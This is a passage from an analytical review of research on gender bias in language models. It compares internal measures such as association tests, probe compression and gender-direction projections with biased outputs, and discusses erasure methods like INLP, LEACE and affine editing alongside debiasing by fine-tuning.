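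The rank correlation between the association test and bias on WinoBias was between 0.83 and 0.91 with the matched words, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the original words. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, plus similar ones, to decide which vectors to alter, so two things changed at once. Moving "physician" closer to "he" directly raises the association score and directly affects how a system reads a sentence about a physician. The high correlation therefore shows that the two scores move together when someone alters the vectors for the relevant words. It is weaker evidence that they would move together across vectors that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text.

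Matching didn't help with hate speech, where the correlations for gender stayed between −0.14 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the position of single words matters less. Even in the pronoun task, an association score of zero didn't guarantee a fair system, because vectors with that score produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

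### Compression, and a correlation that disappeared

The association test measures distances between words. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) instead uses probes to measure how easily gender can be extracted from a model's activations.

Their score, called compression, measures how much a probe can shorten a message that lists gender labels. A list of 1,000 labels, each "female" or "male", takes 1,000 bits to send. If sender and receiver both have the activations, a probe can predict many of the labels, and the message can be shorter. If 250 bits are enough, the compression is 1,000/250 = 4. The bit count includes the labels needed to train the probe, so compression, unlike accuracy alone, is higher for gender information that a probe can learn from a few examples than for information that takes thousands.

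The researchers trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They trained some on the original biographies and others on versions meant to reduce bias, either with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation or without words such as "he" and "she". Compression correlated to varying degrees with many measures of bias in the predictions. It was much more reliable than a version of the association test adapted to activations.

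In one of these comparisons, compression accounted for 57% of the variation in output bias between classifiers (r² = 0.567). Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, then measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies, keeping the same classifiers and output scores, and r² fell to 0.025. The correlation also disappeared for the other output measures.

A plausible explanation is that training on altered biographies mainly changed how the classifiers process biographies. The gender information in a short sentence about a physician and a secretary may not have changed by the same amount. Researchers often measure internal bias on artificial sentences such as "This is Mary", so many published scores could have this problem.

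Orgad and Belinkov also show that output measures can be unstable. For each occupation, they subtracted a classifier's precision for men from its precision for women, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. On the original test biographies, the correlation was 0.71. When they removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, it was −0.89.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 1,000 women and 100 men as nurses, and 900 of the women and 80 of the men are nurses. Its nurse labels are right 90% of the time for women and 80% for men. If a researcher then keeps only 80 of the 900 female nurses in the data, along with the 100 mislabeled women, the labels are right for 80 out of 180 women, or 44%. The classifier now looks worse for women than for men, although its predictions haven't changed. A weak correlation between an internal measure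 and an output measure may therefore be due to the output measure.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

An and colleagues ran the most direct test for names, which is also the source of the pastor example in the background section. They used biographies from the same dataset as the RoBERTa classifiers. For each of 28 occupations, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, removed names and pronouns, and inserted each of their 470 names in turn. This gives about 3.55 million prompts for each of four models, and they describe the total as over 12 million.

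In each prompt, the researchers asked only for the person's occupation. For each name and occupation, they calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of the 270 biographies that the model labeled correctly. If a model correctly labeled 189 of the pastors when they were all called Luis, the rate for Luis would be 70%.

They then summarized each occupation with two numbers:

bias coefficient = correlation, across names, between the name's female share and its true positive rate

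internal coefficient = rank correlation, across names, between the name's projection onto the gender direction and the average probability of the correct occupation

The bias coefficient uses a Pearson correlation and is positive if the model recognises members of an occupation more often when they have female-coded names. In Llama, it was 0.68 for dietitians, 92.8% of whom are women in the dataset, and −0.55 for pastors. In one dietitian's biography, Llama answered "personal trainer" for Duc, Hunter and Dakota and "dietitian" for Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie. The biography mentions the writer's pregnancy, so removing names and pronouns left at least one clue to gender.

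For the internal coefficient, the researchers used the activation at the last mention of the name, which comes after the biography, and averaged its projection over the 270 texts. They then compared the two coefficients across the 28 occupations.

| Model | Rank correlation between the two coefficients |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.90 |

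All four correlations are statistically significant. In occupations where a more female projection was associated with a higher probability of the right answer, the model also tended to do better with female-coded names.

There were exceptions in both directions. For nurses and journalists, the model's accuracy depended on the name's gender, but the internal coefficient did not show it. For physicians and accountants, the internal coefficient suggested a bias that the answers did not have. This can happen because the two coefficients measure different properties of the output. If a male-coded name raises the average probability of "physician" from 85% to 90%, the model may still give the same answer to every biography. The missed bias for nurses is more worrying than these false alarms because nursing is the standard example of a female stereotype.

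An and colleagues describe the relationship as noisy and say that reliably detecting bias from internal representations remains difficult. The correlations may make detection look easier than it is, because the internal coefficient is calculated partly from an output, the probability of the correct occupation. Its other input, the name's projection, correlates strongly with the name's female share, so the two coefficients compare nearly the same things and some agreement between them is almost guaranteed. A researcher still has to run the whole audit to calculate the internal coefficient.

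The experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the projection can often replace official name statistics in explaining which names a model favors. How well this works doesn't seem to depend on the quality of the gender direction. Llama's direction classified names more accurately than Mistral's or Phi's, yet Llama has the lowest correlation in the table.

Neither coefficient measures the size of a bias. If a model's true positive rate rose in a straight line from 80% for the most male-coded names to 81% for the most female-coded, the bias coefficient would be 1. A coefficient of 0.68 could therefore describe a large or small difference between names.

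### Identical prompts for both measures

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, argue that earlier researchers found weak correlations between internal measures and biased outputs partly because they used different prompts, datasets and definitions of bias for each. They measure both with the same short prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse" or "Someone I know loves boxing".

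The prompts cover 14 occupations and 16 sports. As controls, the researchers added months of birth, languages, diseases and favorite colors, which they expected to have little connection with gender. Each item appeared after six neutral openings, such as "My friend" and "This person". They tested instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

For the output measure, each model continued every prompt ten times, giving 60 continuations per item. A larger Llama model labeled each continuation female, male or neutral according to words such as "she" or "father". The score for an item e is

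output score(e) = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

For example, 45 female, 3 male and 12 neutral continuations would give a score of (45 − 3)/60 = 0.70. A model would score 0 if it wrote "she" and "he" equally often, or if it always wrote "they". Bouchouchi and colleagues accept this because they define bias as a preference for one gender, not as a failure to write neutrally.

For the internal measure, they estimated a gender direction v at every layer from pairs such as "she" and "he". They then projected the activation h at the prompt's last token onto it:

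internal score(e) = average of h · v over the six openings

They also measured how far apart the items in a category were. For outputs, they used

output polarization = average of |output score(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

where μ is the category's average output score. Subtracting μ prevents a model that writes "he" by default from looking polarized. If a category contained only a nurse at 0.70 and an electrician at −0.90, μ would be −0.10, both would be 0.80 away from it, and the polarization would be 0.80/1.10, or about 0.73. The internal version is the standard deviation of the internal scores, divided by the average length of the activations, because activations tend to be longer in later layers. The researchers compared it with the values from 200 random directions.

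Llama's continuations were almost always female for nurses and secretaries and male for butchers and electricians. Internal polarization was well above that of random directions for occupations and sports, and about the same as that of random directions for the control categories.

Bouchouchi and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the two scores separately for each category and layer. The correlation was high from the earliest layers for occupations and sports, and close to zero in every layer for the control categories. In Llama, they also found a high correlation when they asked the model for bedtime stories or reading exercises about the same occupations.

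The correlation is probably high in early layers because the last token of a sentence like "My friend is a nurse" is the occupation, and its activation in those layers still largely reflects the vector that the model looks up for that word. The order of the occupations may therefore come mostly from the words themselves, much as in static word vectors, rather than from the rest of the sentence.

The controls show that the method does not find correlations where none exist, but they are an easy test. If a model's gender preference is almost the same for January and June, the ranking of months is mostly noise, and no internal score could match it. The 14 occupations are also easy to rank, since many are strongly stereotyped. A score that only split them correctly into a more female half and a more male half would have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the full order.

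Both scores could also reflect stereotypes in the training text without one influencing the other. Bouchouchi and colleagues addressed this by removing the gender direction, which greatly reduced the polarization of Llama's outputs.

None of their prompts contains a name, so the result doesn't show that a name's projection predicts how a model treats the person. The task is also unusually close to the internal measure. If a model represents "nurse" as female, it is not surprising that it continues with "she". Suggesting a lower salary for Alejandra would be a more distant consequence of the same kind of information. Llama did name some nurses in its outputs, calling them Luna, Emma and Emily in bedtime stories, but the labeling model was instructed to ignore names, so a story about Emily with no pronouns would count as neutral.

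Results were less uniform across three older models. In *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the models' internal and output scores for seven categories of stereotype about women. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.39 for BERT, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The base version of Llama-2, without the chat training, showed an inconsistent pattern. They suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes its outputs correspond more closely to its internal associations.

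That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The published p-values imply about 34 data points for the chat model and 25 for BERT, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance. BERT also had a different task, filling in a missing word, whereas the Llama models continued stories. The base model may have handled the chat format badly because it wasn't trained on it.

### Competence instead of gender

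A gender direction may be the wrong internal measure for predicting bias in decisions about hiring or pay. A model that encodes Alejandra as a woman's name may still represent her as just as capable as Luis. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) therefore looked for a direction that represents expertise, and tested whether demographic details affect a person's position on it.

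Researchers averaged a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The difference gives a direction, and the expertise score is the projection of the model's activations onto it. They tested the score on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations. After each question, the user mentioned a personal detail, such as being a woman or having a low income.

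The output measure was the answer's reading level, based on sentence length, word length and how many words a young pupil would not know. Steering towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and steering away made them simpler. The expertise score also rose when the user had a relevant job, so it seems to measure something like perceived knowledge.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that a user's gender, race and income affected the expertise score, while reading level changed mainly with income. If so, a model can have an internal bias that tests of its outputs miss. The evidence for gender is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption to their averaged results, and the gender gaps they describe within occupations vary greatly by occupation and model. Some differences also contradict the usual stereotypes. For example,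 Gemma-2-9B had particularly high expertise scores for Black and Hispanic women and low ones for White men.

Their second experiment did use names. Each model decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job, based on 111 résumés with names that indicated gender and race. Neither measure differed significantly between groups:

| Model | Hiring rates across four groups (%) | Expertise scores across four groups |
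|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9 to 50.5 | 34.91 to 35.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.6 to 80.2 | 67.01 to 67.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.6 to 95.5 | 0.163 to 0.167 |

The main text nevertheless presents the hiring task as another case where the model's internal representations differ but its behavior doesn't. The published averages for names don't support this interpretation. They don't rule out bias either, because the hiring rates for Gemma-2-2B have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

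The hiring experiment also shows that a direction can influence a decision without predicting it. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it away lowered the rate to 24.8%. Steering also lowered Llama's rate, from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Further tests suggested that Llama relied more on signs of adaptability and teamwork.

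Steering is also much stronger than any effect a name is likely to have. In the question experiment, Fuentes and Mueller generally added or subtracted five times the difference between experts and beginners. If a user's gender moves the score by a hundredth of that difference, its effect on reading level could be too small to detect. They could check whether an internal gap matters in practice by steering a model by the amount that separates women from men.

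### Why the results differ

| Study | Each data point is | Same words or texts for both measures? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | A set of word vectors | Usually not | None that holds generally |
| Katô and Miyao, pronouns | A set of word vectors | Yes | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Katô and Miyao, hate speech | A set of word vectors | Yes | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Orgad and colleagues | A trained classifier | Yes | About 0.75 in one comparison |
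| Orgad and Belinkov | A trained classifier | No | About 0.16 in size |
| An and colleagues | An occupation | Yes | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| Bouchouchi and colleagues | An occupation or sport | Yes | High |

Shared data explains the pattern best. Orgad and Belinkov provide the cleanest evidence, because they changed only the text used for the internal measure. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) makes the related argument that earlier results conflict because studies measured bias inconsistently, for example by comparing the probabilities of stereotyped sentences with a classifier's labels for generated text. Sentence probabilities are themselves outputs, so that comparison doesn't test activations.

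The internal measure has to capture something the task depends on, since the results for hate speech show that shared data alone is not enough. Resolving a pronoun in a WinoBias sentence depends on the link between an occupation and a gender, which the matched association test measures, but judging whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than the position of a few words.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also stress that they compared items within one model, whereas earlier researchers compared different models. A high correlation is easier to get within one model, because different models vary in many ways besides bias. An earlier survey cited in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* found that methods that improved scores on stereotype tests could also change a model's general language ability, so a lower bias score might partly reflect a worse model. But comparing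 different models can't fully explain the weak results, since two of the strong correlations in the table also come from such comparisons.

A high correlation within one model could help an auditor decide which occupations to test first. But an employer choosing between two models needs to know which is less biased overall, and none of these experiments shows that internal scores can predict this for current models and names.

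There is good reason to doubt that the strength of a model's internal gender signal predicts how biased its outputs are. Models differ little in how well they encode common gender-coded names, because they recognise them almost perfectly, but their outputs differ much more. In the salary advice experiment by Born and colleagues, the gap between men and women was about ten times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude is unlikely to be ten times better at recognising Mary as a woman's name. The difference must lie mostly in how the models use that information, which a projection at the name doesn't measure.

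## Removing gender information, or training models not to show it

Researchers can remove gender information from a model's activations and measure how its outputs change. They can also train a model to give less biased answers and measure what its activations still encode. Both experiments give better evidence than a correlation that activations and outputs are linked, because researchers change one and measure the other. For names, the clearest result comes from simulated hiring, where editing the gender and race directions in four models removed most of the gap between groups. Training has mostly changed what models write and left many of the internal associations in place.

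### Erasing gender one direction at a time

Hard debiasing removed a single direction from word vectors and left enough gender information for a classifier to recover. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the removal until linear classifiers found nothing more. They called the method iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights define a direction.
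2. Subtract each vector's projection onto that direction, which makes the classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, remove its direction as well, and continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing learned directions worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions based on pairs such as she–he and Mary–John lowered it only to 80.7%.

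INLP also worked on names, where hard debiasing had failed. On the career and family test, male and female names no longer differed significantly in their associations (p = 0.855). But a small neural network could still recover the gender bias of 85.0% of the words, so much of the information remained in a form that linear classifiers can't use.

The method can also remove a lot of information besides gender. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers when they applied it to BERT's 768-entry vectors for short biographies. They measured bias as the typical difference between women and men in how often an occupation classifier recognised their true occupation. This gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

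That many rounds may be unnecessary. For the names at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the earlier example, removing the diagonal direction was enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) subtracted the projection onto a single direction, the difference between the average female and average male vectors. This blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less. INLP did score better on the Word Embedding Association Test, though the researchers doubt that it removes subtler forms of bias.

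### Why equal averages stop a linear classifier

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues explained this success in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have different average vectors.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average vector. If female-coded and male-coded names have the same average vector, any linear score has the same average in both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore can't increase the loss, so no linear classifier has a lower loss than the best constant guess, which gives every name the same score.

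Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction that separates the group averages in the rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

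Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with an average of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and that the average female-coded name differs from the average male-coded name by (2, 1). For a name at (4, 0), the calculation is:

1. Rescaling halves the first entry. The name moves to (2, 0), and the difference between the groups becomes (1, 1).
2. The projection of (2, 0) onto the direction of (1, 1) is (1, 1).
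3. Undoing the rescaling turns this into (2, 1). Subtracting it from (4, 0) leaves (2, −1).

Subtracting the name's ordinary projection onto the direction of (2, 1) would also equalise the groups, but it would move the name further, to (0.8, −1.6). The average squared change over all names in this example is 2.5 with LEACE and 3.4 with the ordinary projection.

LEACE reduced the gap between how well a classifier recognised women's and men's occupations from BERT's biography vectors from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement, even though a linear classifier could no longer predict gender from the vectors.

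### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure two female-coded names score −2 and 2 along some direction and two male-coded names score −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, but labeling a name female if its score is more than 1.5 from zero classifies all four correctly. The layers of a language model are not linear, so they could in principle use such a rule.

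The guarantee also concerns average loss, not accuracy. If four female-coded names score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four male-coded names score −1, −1, −1 and 3, the averages are again equal. Yet a rule that labels positive scores female and negative scores male gets six of the eight names right. A probe trained in the usual way would not find this rule, because its two errors are large.

LEACE is also limited because it makes the averages exactly equal only in the data used to fit it. This may be why a new classifier in Naowarat and colleagues' experiment still predicted gender slightly better than chance after LEACE was applied.

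In a language model, erasing a concept at one layer may also fail because later layers can recompute it from other words. Belrose and colleagues addressed this by fitting a separate eraser at each layer in order, using activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. They tested the procedure on parts of speech, not gender. Erasing this information from LLaMA-7B raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect, so the model evidently relies on it. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24. Someone who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech, and the same could happen with gender.

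### When gender and occupation go together

A bigger problem arises when gender correlates with what a classifier is supposed to predict. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. One direction in the activations encodes occupation, with nurses at 1 and surgeons at −1 regardless of gender. The women then average 0.6 and the men −0.6, so a linear classifier can use this direction to predict gender.

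If an eraser equalises these averages by removing the difference between nurses and surgeons, the direction becomes useless for predicting occupations. If it keeps that difference, it has to place men 1.2 higher than women within each occupation. Gender can then be read among the nurses, even though it can't be read in the whole dataset.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods whenever a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are associated. Their experiments used image models. In all four models they tested on photographs of faces, they could still detect sensitive attributes among images with the same task label after applying LEACE. The proof does not depend on the kind of data, so it also applies to text and could help explain why the occupation gap came back in the refitted classifier.

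Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated the problem. In their biography experiment, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, which pushes the method to remove gender information within occupations. Name-swap audits avoid the problem if every résumé appears once with each kind of name, because gender and qualifications are then unrelated.

### Moving every name to the midpoint

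Setting a projection to zero can cause the same problem as setting a neuron to zero, because later layers may never normally receive that value. Affine editing avoids this by moving every input to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here u is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. For the two names in the background section, with projections of 2.0 and −2.2, the midpoint is (2.0 − 2.2)/2 = −0.1. Name A has to move by −2.1 and name B by 2.1:

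A′ = (2, 1) − 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.74, −0.68)

B′ = (−1, −2) + 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.26, −0.32)

Both names now have a projection of −0.1, so a method that uses only the gender direction cannot distinguish them. They still differ by (0.48, −0.36), as they would if the projections had been set to zero. Affine editing therefore changes the representations less than removing the projection does, but it erases no more information about gender.

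### Hiring decisions after the edit

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this edit to try to reduce the hiring bias they had found when prompts included realistic company details. They edited four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3.

Karvonen and Marks took the directions from a synthetic dataset by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, not from the résumés. The dataset contains short scenarios that describe decisions such as hiring someone or granting credit. For gender, they averaged a model's activations over the texts about women and over the texts about men, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each entry of the difference by its standard deviation. They did the same for race, using texts about White and Black people. Then they moved the activations to the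 midpoint along both directions, at every token and in every layer, while the model read real résumés from the information technology sector.

Before the edit, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates reached 11 percentage points in Mistral, even though every prompt included an instruction against bias. Gender gaps were generally smaller. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

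This is close to the experiment that name-swap audits lack. The models' interview decisions differed when names and pronouns in the résumés signaled a different gender, and the difference nearly vanished when the researchers neutralised directions they had found in other texts. The models therefore probably used information along these directions to make their decisions. Because the researchers edited race and gender together, the result doesn't show how much neutralising the gender direction alone would have narrowed the gender gap. The directions could also carry information about class or age if the two groups of texts used to find them differed in those respects.

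The edit also worked on résumés that had no racially coded name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly White college. This is encouraging because gender can also be guessed from a résumé's wording after an employer deletes the name.

The side effects varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

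| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this probably doesn't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. The race and gender gaps were at most about 12 points when averaged over the four anti-bias instructions they tested, although some combinations of model, prompt and instruction gave gaps of up to 15. Even if both gaps had averaged 12 points and the edit had raised everyone to the rate of the best-treated group, overall acceptance would have risen by only 12 points. It rose by 13.5, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general.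 In prompts without the company details, where the models showed little bias to begin with, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points.

### Race directions that depended on the prompt

Editing has been less reliable in smaller models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied race, not gender, in Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit students or hire applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

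The researchers searched for a set of directions that could replace the name in its effect on the decision, rather than subtracting averages. They copied one applicant's values on these directions into another applicant's activations and adjusted the directions until this changed the decision the way swapping the names would. For Gemma, the best set had 500 of the 2,048 directions and gave the expected decision in up to 85% of cases.

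Replacing every applicant's values on these directions with the average across races lowered Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Removing the directions entirely, which sets those values to zero, made the model reject every job applicant. In LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by 32% but did not work for hiring.

Nguyen and Tan then applied the directions from Gemma's admissions task to hiring, which reduced the bias score by 63%. But when they presented each admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit cut the average acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because the model now rejected almost everyone.

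It is not clear why Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over so much better. Their models were larger, and they edited one direction per attribute throughout the model, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds at the last token of a single layer. Nguyen and Tan also chose their directions by the effect on decisions in one prompt format, so besides race, those directions may carry information about the decision that could change with the format. Nobody has run both methods on the same models and prompts, so an employer would have to test an edit on the exact prompts it uses.

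### Training a model to write more neutrally

Most developers try to reduce bias through training rather than by editing activations. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested how such training affects the internal associations they had measured for occupations and sports. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on over 12,000 examples from five existing datasets about bias. The models' general ability stayed about the same.

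The outputs changed a great deal. In Llama, the score for electricians moved from −0.90 (almost always male) to −0.17. The effect was weaker in Mistral.

The activations changed less. Llama's occupations and sports moved closer together on the gender direction but remained further apart than on random directions. The rank correlation between the internal scores and the original model's outputs was about as strong after training as before, which shows that the order of the occupations survived but not that the associations kept their full strength. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that training controls the expression of bias without removing the knowledge behind it. It would be more accurate to say that training doesn't remove all of that knowledge, since the internal polarization did fall. Some prompts could bring back much of the bias.

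The improvement also depended on the task. Training reduced the polarization of Llama's outputs from 0.28 to 0.08 when it wrote short reading exercises for learners of English, but did not reduce it at all when it wrote bedtime stories about the same occupations. The training examples came from structured tests of bias, which may be why the improvement did not extend to stories. A developer who checked only the structured tests would have thought the problem was largely solved.

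Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether the outputs depended on the internal associations by removing the gender direction from every layer of the original model as it generated text. The polarization for occupations fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as after training. Removing the direction also reduced polarization in the stories, which training had not done.

Llama therefore uses this direction when it chooses between "she" and "he" for a nurse. The experiment doesn't show whether the same edit would change how the model treats Alejandra. The polarization score also can't show whether the edited model still treated "sister" as female. This is a concern because the neurons that Veloso and Schütze switched off affected both kinds of gender.

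### When encoding and outputs move apart

Training can even make gender easier to detect in a model's internal representations while its outputs become less biased. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared several ways of reducing bias in BERT and RoBERTa. They measured gender encoding on biographies labeled by gender, using compression, the same probe-based score that Orgad and colleagues used.

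One method is to continue training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Another is to change the gendered words in the training text, either during additional training or when training the model from scratch. The table shows compression in the last layer and scores on three output tests. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 100 on the other two.

| Model | Compression | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair |
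|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original | 23.47 | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 |
| BERT-base, more dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 |
| BERT-large, original | 23.08 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| BERT-large, changed words afterwards | 20.34 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |
| BERT-large, changed words from the start | 11.98 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |

With more dropout, BERT-base improved on all three output tests, though gender became slightly easier to extract. Compression rose only about 5%, so the rise matters less than the fact that compression didn't fall. The two versions of BERT-large in the last two rows have almost the same DiFair score, so a developer couldn't tell from those scores alone that compression is much lower in the one trained on changed text from the start.

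Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that developers should address bias during the original training instead of correcting it later. That follows if the goal is to reduce how much gender information a model encodes, but it is less clear that encoding less makes the model fairer. When they trained the models to predict occupations, the gender information in the last layers fell sharply, and they suggest that the bias remaining in such classifiers may come mainly from the final step that turns activations into an answer.

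Their definition of bias is also broader than the evidence supports. They count a model as biased if gender is much easier to extract from its activations than from those of an untrained copy. But the biographies contain words such as "she", which any model that understands English should register, so high compression on these texts partly reflects how well a model reads.

### Does the remaining information matter?

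Researchers disagree about how to interpret gender information that remains after the outputs improve. Bouchouchi and colleagues see it as a latent risk, because associations that no longer affect one task can still affect another, as in their bedtime stories. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar worry that in systems that search for suitable résumés, a model that encodes gender strongly could let it influence the ranking. On this view, output tests alone can't establish that a model is safe to use, because nobody can test every task.

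The opposing argument is that models need much of this information. Without any information about the gender of names, a model can't choose a likely pronoun for Mary, and it would translate badly into languages that mark gender. "Mary is a lawyer" should normally become "Mary est avocate" in French, but a model that didn't use the name would probably write the masculine "avocat". Detecting discrimination can require the same information. If a payroll file lists only names and salaries, a model can't detect that the women earn less unless it can infer which employees are likely to be women.

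Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, offer some evidence for the last point, though for race rather than gender. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. When they asked the models directly whether they agreed with negative statements about "black", alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", alignment increased biased pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%.

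In these pairing tasks, the activations of a smaller aligned Llama 3 model represented "black" and "white" mostly as colors, while those of the base model represented them as both colors and races. Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model failed to apply its training against racial bias because it did not represent the task as involving race. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race, and biased pairings in the smaller model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race lowered the figure to 42.4%.

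The experiment supports the idea that a model may have to recognise a group in order to avoid stereotyping it. But the measured bias could largely reflect associations with the color black rather than with people. When the prompt made clear that the words were colors, the aligned 70B model still gave 93.6% of the pairings that counted as biased. Sun and colleagues count these pairings anyway, because someone could plausibly read them as racial. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, which aren't also colors, the figure was only 38.5%. Gender-coded names are much more like these names than like "black" and "white", so the finding gives little reason to expect that aligned models overlook the gender of Mary or John.

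Recognizing a group doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. In the hiring experiment, the models favored women and Black candidates despite instructions not to discriminate in either direction, and hiding race and gender made their decisions more equal. Recognizing race and gender seems to have caused bias in hiring, even though recognizing race reduced it in the word pairings.

The case for keeping gender information is therefore strong for a general-purpose model, which has to translate and write about people as well as judge them. It is much weaker for a single hiring decision, where the applicant's gender should make no difference. Developers can treat the two cases differently, because an edit like Karvonen and Marks's leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company could apply the edit while the model screens résumés and switch it off when the model translates a letter from Mary.
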